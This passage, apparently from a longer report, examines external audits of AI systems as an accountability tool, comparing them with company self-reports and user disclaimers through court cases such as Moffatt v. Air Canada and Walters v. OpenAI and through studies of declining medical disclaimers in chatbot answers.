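# Independent External Audits of AI Systems as a Means of Accountability

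## What an external audit is and what accountability requires

An external audit of an AI system is a check of the system, or of the company behind it, by someone who does not answer to that company. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the company's claims or the requirements of a law or standard, and reports a conclusion. Investors have long relied on similar checks of company accounts, and shoppers rely on them for food and electrical goods.

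External auditing of AI is young, and much of what the public knows about a commercial model still comes from the company that built it. Users see disclaimers that answers may be wrong or that nobody should rely on them. Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests, limits and safeguards, and some publish risk reports, which argue from evidence about how dangerous their models are. All of these are self-reports. Whether external audits hold AI companies to account better than self-reports do is largely a question of fact, and court rulings, field tests and experiments provide relevant evidence. But we can't answer it without first defining what counts as an audit and what accountability requires.

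### Audits, evaluations, certificates and inspections

ISO 19011, the international guideline on auditing, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far an organisation meets the audit criteria. This wording appears in *1st 2nd 3rd party audits explained*, a guide from the American standards body ANSI. The criteria can be a clause in a law, a technical standard, or a promise the organisation itself made. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), an effective external audit must also end in a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that the people relying on it can act.

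An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software or how often it refuses a dangerous request. Suppose a developer claims that its model performs as well as a doctor, and an evaluation finds that the model answers 90 of 100 medical questions correctly. That result becomes part of an audit when someone independent compares it with the claim, asks whether the questions were a fair test of that claim, and reports whether the claim holds.

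Auditors may also need to examine much more than the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that risk arises from a company's security, its internal use of unreleased systems and how it makes release decisions, so an accurate test of one model can still give a wrong impression of the company's overall risk.

An audit can result in a certificate, which a certification body issues if it finds that an organisation conforms to a published standard. For AI, the usual example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A company can hold that certificate and still sell a model that gets many answers wrong, because the standard does not cover the accuracy of a model's answers.

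Government inspectors differ from private auditors mainly in their powers. An inspector acts for the state under a statute that typically allows the inspector to demand records or entry and to start enforcement. A private auditor usually gets only the access that a contract grants or the company volunteers. The boundary is not sharp in the literature. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) groups statutory and regulatory audits with certification audits, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts "regulatory inspection and certification" as one of five types of audit.

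### Who does the checking

Auditors classify checks by the relation between the checker and the checked. When a bakery's manager reviews its cleaning log, that is a first-party check. When a supermarket that sells the bakery's bread sends someone to look at the kitchen, that is a second-party check, because a customer is checking its supplier. When an organic certifier that belongs to neither business visits the bakery, that is a third-party check.

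The scheme becomes unclear when the company being audited hires the auditor, which is common in AI. *Addressing the regulatory gap* classes hired contractors, including the "big four" accounting firms, as second parties and reserves "third party" for organisations with no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls hired auditors "external" and uses "third-party" for those the company did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a consultant may not count as external oversight at all if the company pays them. It adds that work by journalists and academics, however useful, does not conventionally count as auditing.

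The dispute over what counts as an external audit reflects a trade-off between access and independence. An auditor hired by the company has access to the system but also an interest in being hired again, while a journalist who owes the company nothing has to work without that access. It seems best to define external audits by the auditor's independence, and to treat payment as one of the things that can damage it. By this definition, academics who test a product against its maker's published accuracy figure and publish their findings have carried out an external audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* would not count their work as one, because it requires formal access to the system.

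Independence also requires more than taking part in an evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines it as freedom to choose methods, interpret results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. The paper describes a 2025 joint test of AI agents by an international network of government AI safety institutes. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise. No document shows Kenya running a model. The Kenyan staff were credited as co-authors, but it is unclear whether they could have repeated the test on their own.

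### How much an auditor can see

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. When a user types a question, the model computes further numbers, called activations, to produce an answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) grades auditors' access by how much of the model's weights and activations they can reach.

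With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access also reveals some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. White-box access opens the whole model, so the auditor can study its weights and activations and train it further to see whether hidden abilities surface. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers material about the model such as code, training data and the findings of internal tests.

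One argument against relying on black-box access alone is that there are far too many possible inputs for an auditor to test more than a small fraction, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A developer who learns the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

Papers define these labels differently. Brundage and colleagues class access to a model's written reasoning, the working it produces before an answer, as grey-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) allow it under black-box access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access covers usage logs, the standing instructions given to a model and records of the tools it used, but not the weights. So "grey-box" in an audit report means little unless the auditor also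 lists what the company provided.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* also identifies who typically has each level of access. The model's owner has white-box access, and a business that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access. An outside regulator who arrives after an incident, acting for the public, has only black-box access, the most limited of the three, and needs the owner's cooperation to see anything more.

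Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. Time can be very short. The private evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

### The case for self-reports

The developer knows the most about its system. It holds the weights, training data, logs and unpublished test results, and it employs the people who remember why they chose one safeguard over another. An outsider starts with none of this and may spend days on a result that an engineer could explain in a minute. Some details, such as methods for getting round a safeguard, should also stay secret, and an internal team can work on those without risking a leak by sharing them with outsiders.

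A published claim also gives an auditor something to test. If a company states that its model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with building a weapon, an auditor can ask for the list of requests, run them again and report whether the figure holds. Where a company publishes nothing, the auditor must rely on general standards, which are still underdeveloped in AI. Self-reports can therefore support audits as well as compete with them, and a rule that punished companies for every candid admission could leave auditors with fewer claims to test.

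Self-reports are weak because the firm that judges whether a model is safe enough also gains from releasing it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Charnock and colleagues point out that stable outside access keeps a developer from publishing only its best test runs. Readers might discount the Brundage paper a little because many of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, among them Apollo Research and the non-profit METR. But it is hard to dispute its basic observation that company statements draw on inside access but lack the credibility of a disinterested party, and that outsiders who may be disinterested often cannot see enough.

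### Accountability as a relationship

The word "accountable" began in bookkeeping. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), follows other scholars in tracing it to 1085, when William I of England required landowners to render a count of their possessions for the Domesday Books. Citizens now expect the authorities to account to them instead. People now also use the word broadly, to mean openness, fairness or good government. Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, wanted a definition narrow enough to show whether accountability is present in a given case.

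Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is at issue. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional body or even a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions, including whether the information is adequate, and pass judgment. The actor may then face consequences, from fines and damages to a ruined reputation.

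Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, even if they are never imposed, because otherwise the actor is only providing information without committing to anything. This seems right, at least for companies, because a firm that can ignore every finding without consequences has little reason to answer hard questions.

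Transparency is therefore not the same as accountability. A company may publish hundreds of pages that are very useful to a forum, but publishing them does not by itself oblige the company to answer anyone's questions. Bovens also allows one body to find fault and another to impose the consequence. Ombudsmen and audit offices can expose waste but usually cannot order anyone to stop it; they report to a minister or a parliament, which can. He calls this "diagonal" accountability. An external auditor of an AI company is in much the same position, except that it may have no body with that power to report to.

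Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, which, unlike AI companies, hold power on behalf of voters. His definition still applies to AI companies because it doesn't require the actor to work for the forum, just as defendants don't have to work for the courts that judge them.

### Five questions

Two years before Bovens, the Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw divided accountability into six questions in *Structuring a “Dense Complexity”* (2005): who is accountable, to whom, about what, through what processes, by what standards and with what effects. He thought it was always false to call officials simply "unaccountable", because everyone answers to somebody for something. In his view, a useful critic says which of the six answers is unsatisfactory.

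Five questions are enough to assess the accountability of an AI company: who answers, to whom, on what evidence, against what standard, and with what consequence? The first two come from Bovens's actor and forum. The forum also needs evidence to question the actor and a standard to judge it by. Mashaw's "about what" and "through what processes" largely fall under the question about evidence, which is where an audit can add the most. A company could answer to a strong regulator, under a clear rule with heavy fines, and still escape accountability if all the regulator's facts came from the company.

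The questions separate two familiar documents quite sharply: the chatbot notice that the system "can make mistakes", and a published audit report.

| Question | "Can make mistakes" notice | Published audit report |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | Nobody; checking falls to the user | A named company, for a named system on a given date |
| To whom? | All users at once, with no way to ask anything back | The auditor during the work, then any reader with power to act |
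| On what evidence? | None | Whatever the auditor saw and tested, minus redactions |
| Against what standard? | None; any error rate fits | The claims, law or standard within the audit's scope |
| With what consequence? | None by itself, though a court may weigh it | None by itself, unless a law, contract or buyer attaches one |

The notice is true and short, reaches people as they use the system, and may prompt some of them to check an answer. But it doesn't distinguish a system that is wrong once in ten answers from one that is wrong once in ten thousand. Customers might still hold producers to account through the market, which Mashaw counts as a form of accountability because producers who disappoint on quality or price lose sales. The political scientist Richard Mulgan, whom Mashaw quotes, disagrees because he thinks accountability requires someone with the authority to demand an explanation.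 Even if Mashaw is right, customers can only punish poor quality that they can detect, and the notice doesn't help them detect it because it is the same on good and bad products. People harmed by a chatbot they have never used also can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to state its scope, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the conditions under which those conclusions hold, and a grade on their proposed scale of AI assurance levels. They accept that the public may get a redacted version while the company's board reads the full report. They also warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. Readers can also expect too much of an audit. Financial auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the public's tendency to take a clean audit as a guarantee against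 fraud, when the auditor's task was more limited.

### Where the law attaches a consequence

An auditor's finding, like a user's complaint, often costs a company nothing unless a court rules against the company. Most claims over harmful AI output depend on a few legal concepts.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom that care was owed. The injured person has to show what a careful company would have done, which is difficult while standards of care for frontier AI remain unsettled, as Brundage and colleagues put it. They expect audits to help because an audit done before the harm can document how careful the company was, and this evidence may count for or against the company.

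Contract terms are the promises and limits that two parties have accepted, including the terms of use that most people click through. A company can use them to say that it does not guarantee accuracy or to cap what it will pay. Courts may refuse to enforce a term that is unfair or that the customer had no reasonable chance to read, and a contract does not normally bind someone who is not a party to it.

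Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm caused by a defective product. In many legal systems, the firm must pay even if it took every care. The defect may be a flaw in the design or manufacture, or a missing warning. Jurisdictions differ on whether software counts as a product.

A disclaimer's legal effect depends on the type of claim. In a negligence case, the company can cite it as evidence of care or as a reason the user should not have trusted the answer. In a contract case, the question is whether it became part of the agreement. In a product liability case, it may count as the legally required warning, but a warning does not necessarily excuse a design that the company could have made safer at reasonable cost.

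## Disclaimers in court: Air Canada's chatbot and Walters v. OpenAI

Two early rulings on chatbots had opposite outcomes. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's bad advice. In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit over ChatGPT output that contained a false accusation of embezzlement. OpenAI had warned its users many times that ChatGPT makes mistakes, while nothing in the Canadian ruling suggests that Air Canada's chatbot carried a warning. The cases also differed in much else, including whether anyone relied on the chatbot and lost money, so the warnings may not explain the different outcomes.

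### The airline's chatbot

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow requests after travel. Moffatt booked flights there and back for $794.98 and $845.38, applied for the reduction and later sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not pay.

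Moffatt, who had no lawyer, claimed $880 in the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's online small-claims tribunal. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, made an untrue or misleading statement, and was careless in making it, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

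Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

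The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct rule. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. Finally, the airline relied on its tariff, the standard terms on which it carries passengers. Rivers held that a company cannot prove a contractual defence without producing the contract, and the airline had not given the tribunal a copy.

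He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02 in Canadian dollars. (Two $10 slips in the ruling's arithmetic seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

Air Canada's argument about the link came closest to pleading a disclaimer, since it amounted to saying that the customer should have checked. It failed, but the ruling doesn't settle what would happen if a chatbot carried a clear warning beside every answer, which might make reliance less reasonable. We also don't know whether the tariff would have protected the airline. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts.

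Moffatt needed very little evidence. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was. Rivers could decide the case without knowing that, or how often the chatbot was wrong, because a screenshot showed one answer that contradicted the company's own policy page.

### The radio host and ChatGPT

Frederick Riehl edits AmmoLand.com, a gun-rights website. In May 2023 he sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group that had just sued the attorney general of Washington State, and he used ChatGPT to summarize the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the session from the chat logs. Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new chat, entered a link to the document, and got a reply that the system had no internet access and could not read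 documents. When he entered the link again, he got a summary of a different lawsuit, about embezzlement from the foundation. After another attempt, the output named the embezzler as Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host and a friend of Riehl's for more than a decade.

No such lawsuit existed. Riehl searched for the case number and found an unrelated case, then called the head of the foundation, Alan Gottlieb, who confirmed that the story was made up. This took about an hour and a half. Riehl published nothing about the accusation. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts again and could not reproduce the error. Walters sued OpenAI a month later.

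The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let the suit go ahead in January 2024 without giving reasons. After both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on 19 May 2025. She gave three independent grounds: how a reasonable reader would take the output, OpenAI's lack of fault, and the absence of damages.

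### What a reasonable reader would believe

Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way.

OpenAI could point to many warnings. In announcing ChatGPT, it acknowledged that the system sometimes writes "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Users saw another warning when they signed up or logged in. The terms of use, which Riehl accepted in January 2023 and again on the day of the chat, advised users to check the output, with human review if necessary. A line directly below the text box warned of inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts". During the chat, Riehl also received notices that the model had no internet access and that its knowledge ended in September 2021.

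Besides the general warnings, the judge relied on notices shown during the chat and Riehl's admission that he knew the output was false, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025). The order, as quoted by the law professor Eric Goldman in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, also cites Riehl's past experience of "flat-out fictional" answers and concludes that a reasonable user like him would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". The ruling does not go as far as saying that nobody could take ChatGPT at its word. Under the legal test, the hypothetical reader has "time for reflection", according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, so someone who is alarmed at first and then checks still counts as a reasonable reader who was not misled.

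The evidence that Riehl disbelieved the output is less clear than the ruling suggests. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quotes Riehl's testimony that he found the statements "very convincing" and was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters". Riehl also testified that he didn't believe the notice about internet access, because later output contradicted it. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its brief that Riehl at one point suspected the output might describe some other, real lawsuit, but argues that no reasonable user would have read it that way.

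The journalist had seen the warnings, had the real complaint and knew Walters well, yet he still wanted a phone call to be sure. He did check, as users are warned to do. But a reader who knew none of the people involved would have had much less reason to be suspicious.

Walters also objected to the principle, comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits to not knowing whether a story is true and tells it anyway. In a case about a novel, Georgia's courts had already held that the label "fiction" doesn't protect an author if readers could reasonably take a passage as fact about a real person. Walters argued that ChatGPT deserves less protection than a novel because OpenAI offers it as a research tool. This argument has some force, though a warning that covers every answer changes how a sensible reader treats each one.

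### Fault and damages

Walters also had to show that OpenAI was at fault. In Georgia, a private person must prove at least negligence, while a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. Cason found that Walters met neither standard.

On negligence, Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, described the company's efforts to reduce false output as industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut him. According to the order, as quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, OpenAI took reasonable care by working to make false output less likely and by giving users "robust and recurrent warnings".

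Walters's lawyer argued at the hearing that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people, the ABA Journal reported. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, because developers would have to pay for every false statement no matter how careful they had been.

Walters argued that OpenAI's warnings were evidence of malice, because a company that constantly reminds users of its product's errors plainly knows that it is spreading falsehoods. The judge required evidence of knowledge about the specific output. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes her finding that there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output Riehl received would probably be false. It's hard to see how a plaintiff could meet this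 test when a machine writes the statement and no employee reads it first. A complaint to the company might change that, since the company would then know about the falsehood if its system repeated it.

Walters admitted in his deposition that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual losses. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires.

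The warnings therefore helped OpenAI on the first two grounds but were irrelevant to the third. Since each ground was enough to decide the case, Walters would have lost even without them. Goldman thinks we can learn little from such a weak case about when developers are liable. He adds that if the disclaimers were enough to defeat a defamation claim, there would be nothing left to litigate in suits of this kind.

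AEI welcomes the ruling because it encourages companies both to warn users and to reduce errors. But a warning costs almost nothing while reducing errors is expensive, and the court credited OpenAI for both without any figure for how many errors remained. Goldman also doubts that the industry standard is a good measure of care, since a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets that standard and will probably always meet it. The only expert evidence on OpenAI's care came from OpenAI's witness. An independent measurement of how often ChatGPT makes false accusations against real people, compared with rival systems, might have given Walters some of the evidence he lacked.

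### Later defamation suits

Companies have kept using this defence. In January 2026 Google told a federal judge in Illinois that its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, could not have defamed a man. Law360's *Google: Disclaimers Mean Users Wouldn't Believe AI Overviews Convey Facts* (2026) reports that Google argued ordinary users would not think the summaries conveyed facts, given the disclaimers. This argument covers everybody who uses a search engine, not just one experienced user as in *Walters*.

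A Munich court rejected a similar argument after Google's AI Overviews wrongly linked two local publishers to scams and subscription traps (Jacqueline So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). Google argued that users largely know that AI-generated information is unreliable and can follow the links to check it. The judges replied that the summaries contained complete statements of their own, with no hint that they might be unreliable, and that users' ability to do further research did not excuse Google. They also noted that Google was defending its feature by calling it untrustworthy. They issued a temporary injunction against repeating the claims and ordered Google to pay 80 percent of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal.

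The Munich judges also worried that the publishers would have nobody to sue if Google was not liable, because the websites behind the summary had never made the accusation. *Walters* raises the same problem, because the warnings that helped to defeat Walters's claim were addressed to Riehl. Defamation depends on what readers believe, so a person can lose a remedy because of a notice shown to someone else. This makes disclaimers more powerful in defamation than in contract, which normally binds only the parties.

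In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit over Google's Bard chatbot, which he says linked him to sexual assault and a white supremacist. Starbuck still has to prove his case. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge applied ordinary defamation rules and left the novel questions for later.

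Nataly Tedone (2026) writes in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that an English court might also rule for the company on facts like those in *Walters*, because claimants in England must show serious harm to their reputation. She is less sure that the court would give the same reasons. As people come to trust AI systems and use them at work, it becomes harder to argue that a reasonable reader doesn't take their answers as fact. If so, disclaimers will protect companies less as their products improve.

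### When a chatbot harms its user

In suits over injury or death, the companies' terms of use matter more. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It argued that he had broken its terms, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using the service for self-harm. It also cited a clause in which users agree to use ChatGPT at their own risk and not to treat its output as their only source of truth. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times.

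The developer of another chatbot, Character.AI, relied mainly on a free speech defense when the mother of a 14-year-old sued it in Florida. In May 2025 the judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also allowed product liability claims over the app's design to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

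On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and there are dozens of private suits. The eight states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for young users and that "no system can be perfect".

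One of the states' main complaints against OpenAI is that it misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). This complaint concerns what OpenAI said about its own safety work, and a notice that answers may be wrong does not correct a false impression of how carefully a company tests.

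To decide this, the courts will need to know what testing took place, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence. Some evidence comes from outside the company. The watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced in August, don't work as intended. But Fortune notes that all of the incidents in the complaints may predate that version.

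### The European Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes liability without fault and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Companies cannot limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person by contract, for example with a clause making users accept all the risk. The previous directive, from 1985, had the same ban, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software.

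Warnings still matter under the directive, since courts must consider a product's labelling and instructions when deciding whether it is defective. But according to the preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive also lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses. This could help claimants who, like Walters, have no independent evidence of how a system performs.

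The directive would have helped neither Moffatt nor Walters. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not an overpriced ticket or a damaged reputation. It's also unclear how far it covers bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that a newspaper containing incorrect health advice was not a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. The new directive's preamble likewise says that information is not a product. A chatbot's developer will probably argue that the chatbot's answers are information, and an injured user will reply that the fault lies in the software that produced them.

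### What disclaimers are for

Companies have used disclaimers to resist liability, but this doesn't show that they wrote them mainly for that purpose. If they did, we would expect lawyers to draft the warnings, and companies to put them where they can easily prove that a user saw them. We would also expect companies to cite the warnings when sued, but not to measure whether they change what users do. A company that mainly wanted to inform its users would involve its product designers, warn most strongly where errors do most damage, and revise any warning that users ignored.

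Little is publicly known about who drafts the disclaimers. Terms of use read as if lawyers wrote them. But OpenAI's first warning appeared under the heading "Limitations" in the announcement of what it then called a free research preview, and researchers routinely list the limits of their work. The warning also predated Walters's suit, which AEI describes as the first defamation case of its kind. Who wrote the line below the text box, and why, is not public.

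The evidence on placement is mixed. Users are likely to see a line beside the text box, and a company that only wanted legal protection could have left it in the terms of use. But the same line appeared whether someone asked for a poem or for the name of an embezzler. The notices in Riehl's chat were more specific but unreliable, because he was told first that the system could not read the document and then that it could.

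The record on measurement fits the liability explanation better. When OpenAI argued from its warnings in *Walters*, it cited their wording, where they appeared, an affidavit that Riehl had accepted the terms, and his testimony, but no study of how many users notice the warnings or check answers because of them. Such a study may exist, since a legal brief includes only what helps the case. But a company could easily run one by showing the warning to half of its users and comparing how often each half checks an answer, and a good result would have helped OpenAI's argument.

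Court cases provide the clearest evidence of how companies use disclaimers, but probably the weakest evidence of why they adopt them. OpenAI and Google have both relied on disclaimers in court, and OpenAI also used its terms to argue that users are "responsible" for ChatGPT's output, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. But defendants cite whatever helps them, including material they created for other reasons. For example, a hospital that records doses to protect its patients will also produce those records when a patient sues.

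The law itself often requires warnings, which is also a good objection to the claim that disclaimers are mainly about liability. A missing warning can make a product defective. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. In Georgia, Cason counted OpenAI's warnings as part of the care it owed. A company may therefore publish the same warning, perhaps drafted by a lawyer, whether it wants to inform users or only to avoid paying damages. On the present evidence, the claim about liability is plausible for clauses that put all the risk on the user, but unproven for the short warnings that users see on screen.

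The *Walters* ruling gave OpenAI credit for warning Riehl repeatedly, without evidence that such warnings make users in general more careful. A company can meet that standard with a notice that almost everyone ignores. Proposals to give audited companies legal protection run a similar risk if they reward companies for having an audit, regardless of its quality. Researchers can test whether warnings inform people by measuring what they do after seeing one, without knowing why the company wrote it.

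## Medical warnings and system cards: what disclosure tells users

By 2025, leading AI models had almost stopped including statements such as "I am not a doctor" in their answers, although patients can still sue over bad medical advice from a chatbot. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured the decline in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* by putting the same 500 questions to 17 language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

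The questions came from common Google searches and from medical sites such as WebMD and Drugs.com, and a physician reviewed them. They included 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. The researchers put each question to each model three times between February and April 2025, so the years in their results are the models' release years. They counted only statements of the model's own limits as disclaimers, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and did not count advice to see a doctor.

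The only model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included a disclaimer in 26.3 percent of its answers. The average was 12.4 percent for models from 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025. Of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 1.8 percent of answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1 percent.

A single model is a weak baseline, and most of its disclaimers concerned mental health. They appeared in 80.7 percent of its mental health answers but only 0.3 percent of its answers on drug safety. Rates also differed widely between companies, which the averages don't show. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, had a disclaimer rate of 57.2 percent, more than double that of GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the rate fell over time at all four companies that had a 2025 model in the study, so the choice of models does not fully explain the decline.

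The figures for medical images are less reliable. Sharma and colleagues also showed models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?", and report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer for 26.9 percent of mammograms, 68.8 percent of X-rays and 26 percent of skin images, and a simple average over the four 2025 models is about 10 percent. The reported 1.05 percent may be 10.5 percent with a misplaced decimal point, in which case disclaimers on images only roughly halved in two years.

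The definition of a disclaimer matters even more. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025 and found that 97 percent of the answers advised seeing a professional. Grok 3, one of the four, never produced a disclaimer in the earlier study, but 89 percent of its answers here told the patient to see a doctor, sometimes urgently. The questions differed, since Reis and colleagues chose only patients with undiagnosed symptoms, but models seem to have dropped the statement about themselves and kept the referral. The referral is surely more useful to someone with chest pain.

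Newer models don't clearly continue the trend. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, found health disclaimers in 82.8 percent of text answers from models including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For questions with images, the rate was 28 percent. The study used only 30 questions, five of them with images.

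### Why a company might drop a warning

The decline in disclaimers is some evidence that companies did not include them mainly to limit their liability. Their legal exposure did not shrink between 2022 and 2025, and a company worried about lawsuits would have little reason to remove a sentence that is easy to keep.

Someone who favours the liability explanation can reply that the disclaimer in the models' answers was redundant. The researchers used a programming interface, so they did not see the notice that ChatGPT's users see below the text box. Warnings also remained in the terms of use. *Natural language processing in the era of large language models* quotes OpenAI's warning against using output "as a substitute for professional advice" and a similar one from Google that mentions medical, legal and financial advice. If a company's lawyers think those warnings are enough, it can remove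 the disclaimers from its answers without feeling more exposed to liability.

The same data are hard to reconcile with the view that disclaimers are there to inform users. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave almost no warnings in its answers about drug interactions, and a company that wanted to warn patients where errors do most harm would hardly have left them out there. A patient who gets a wrong answer needs the warning just as much when the model is usually right, and perhaps more, if its good record has made the patient less careful. Improved accuracy is therefore a poor argument for fewer warnings, even though Sharma and colleagues found that models which read medical images more accurately included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of -0.64).

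It's also possible that nobody decided to remove the disclaimers. Developers train models partly on which answers people prefer, and people may prefer answers without repeated caveats. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause because the companies don't publish how they train this behaviour. The decline therefore weakens liability as an explanation for warnings inside answers, but not much as an explanation for terms of use.

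Even when AI systems include disclaimers, they may not put them on the answers that most need them. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional eye cases and found almost no linear relation between the share of DeepSeek R1's answers that had a disclaimer and the share that could cause harm. A patient would therefore have learned very little about whether an answer was dangerous from whether it had a disclaimer.

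### Whether warnings change what people do

How much users lost when the disclaimers were removed depends on whether anyone had acted on them. Several randomised experiments have tested general warnings, and most found no effect.

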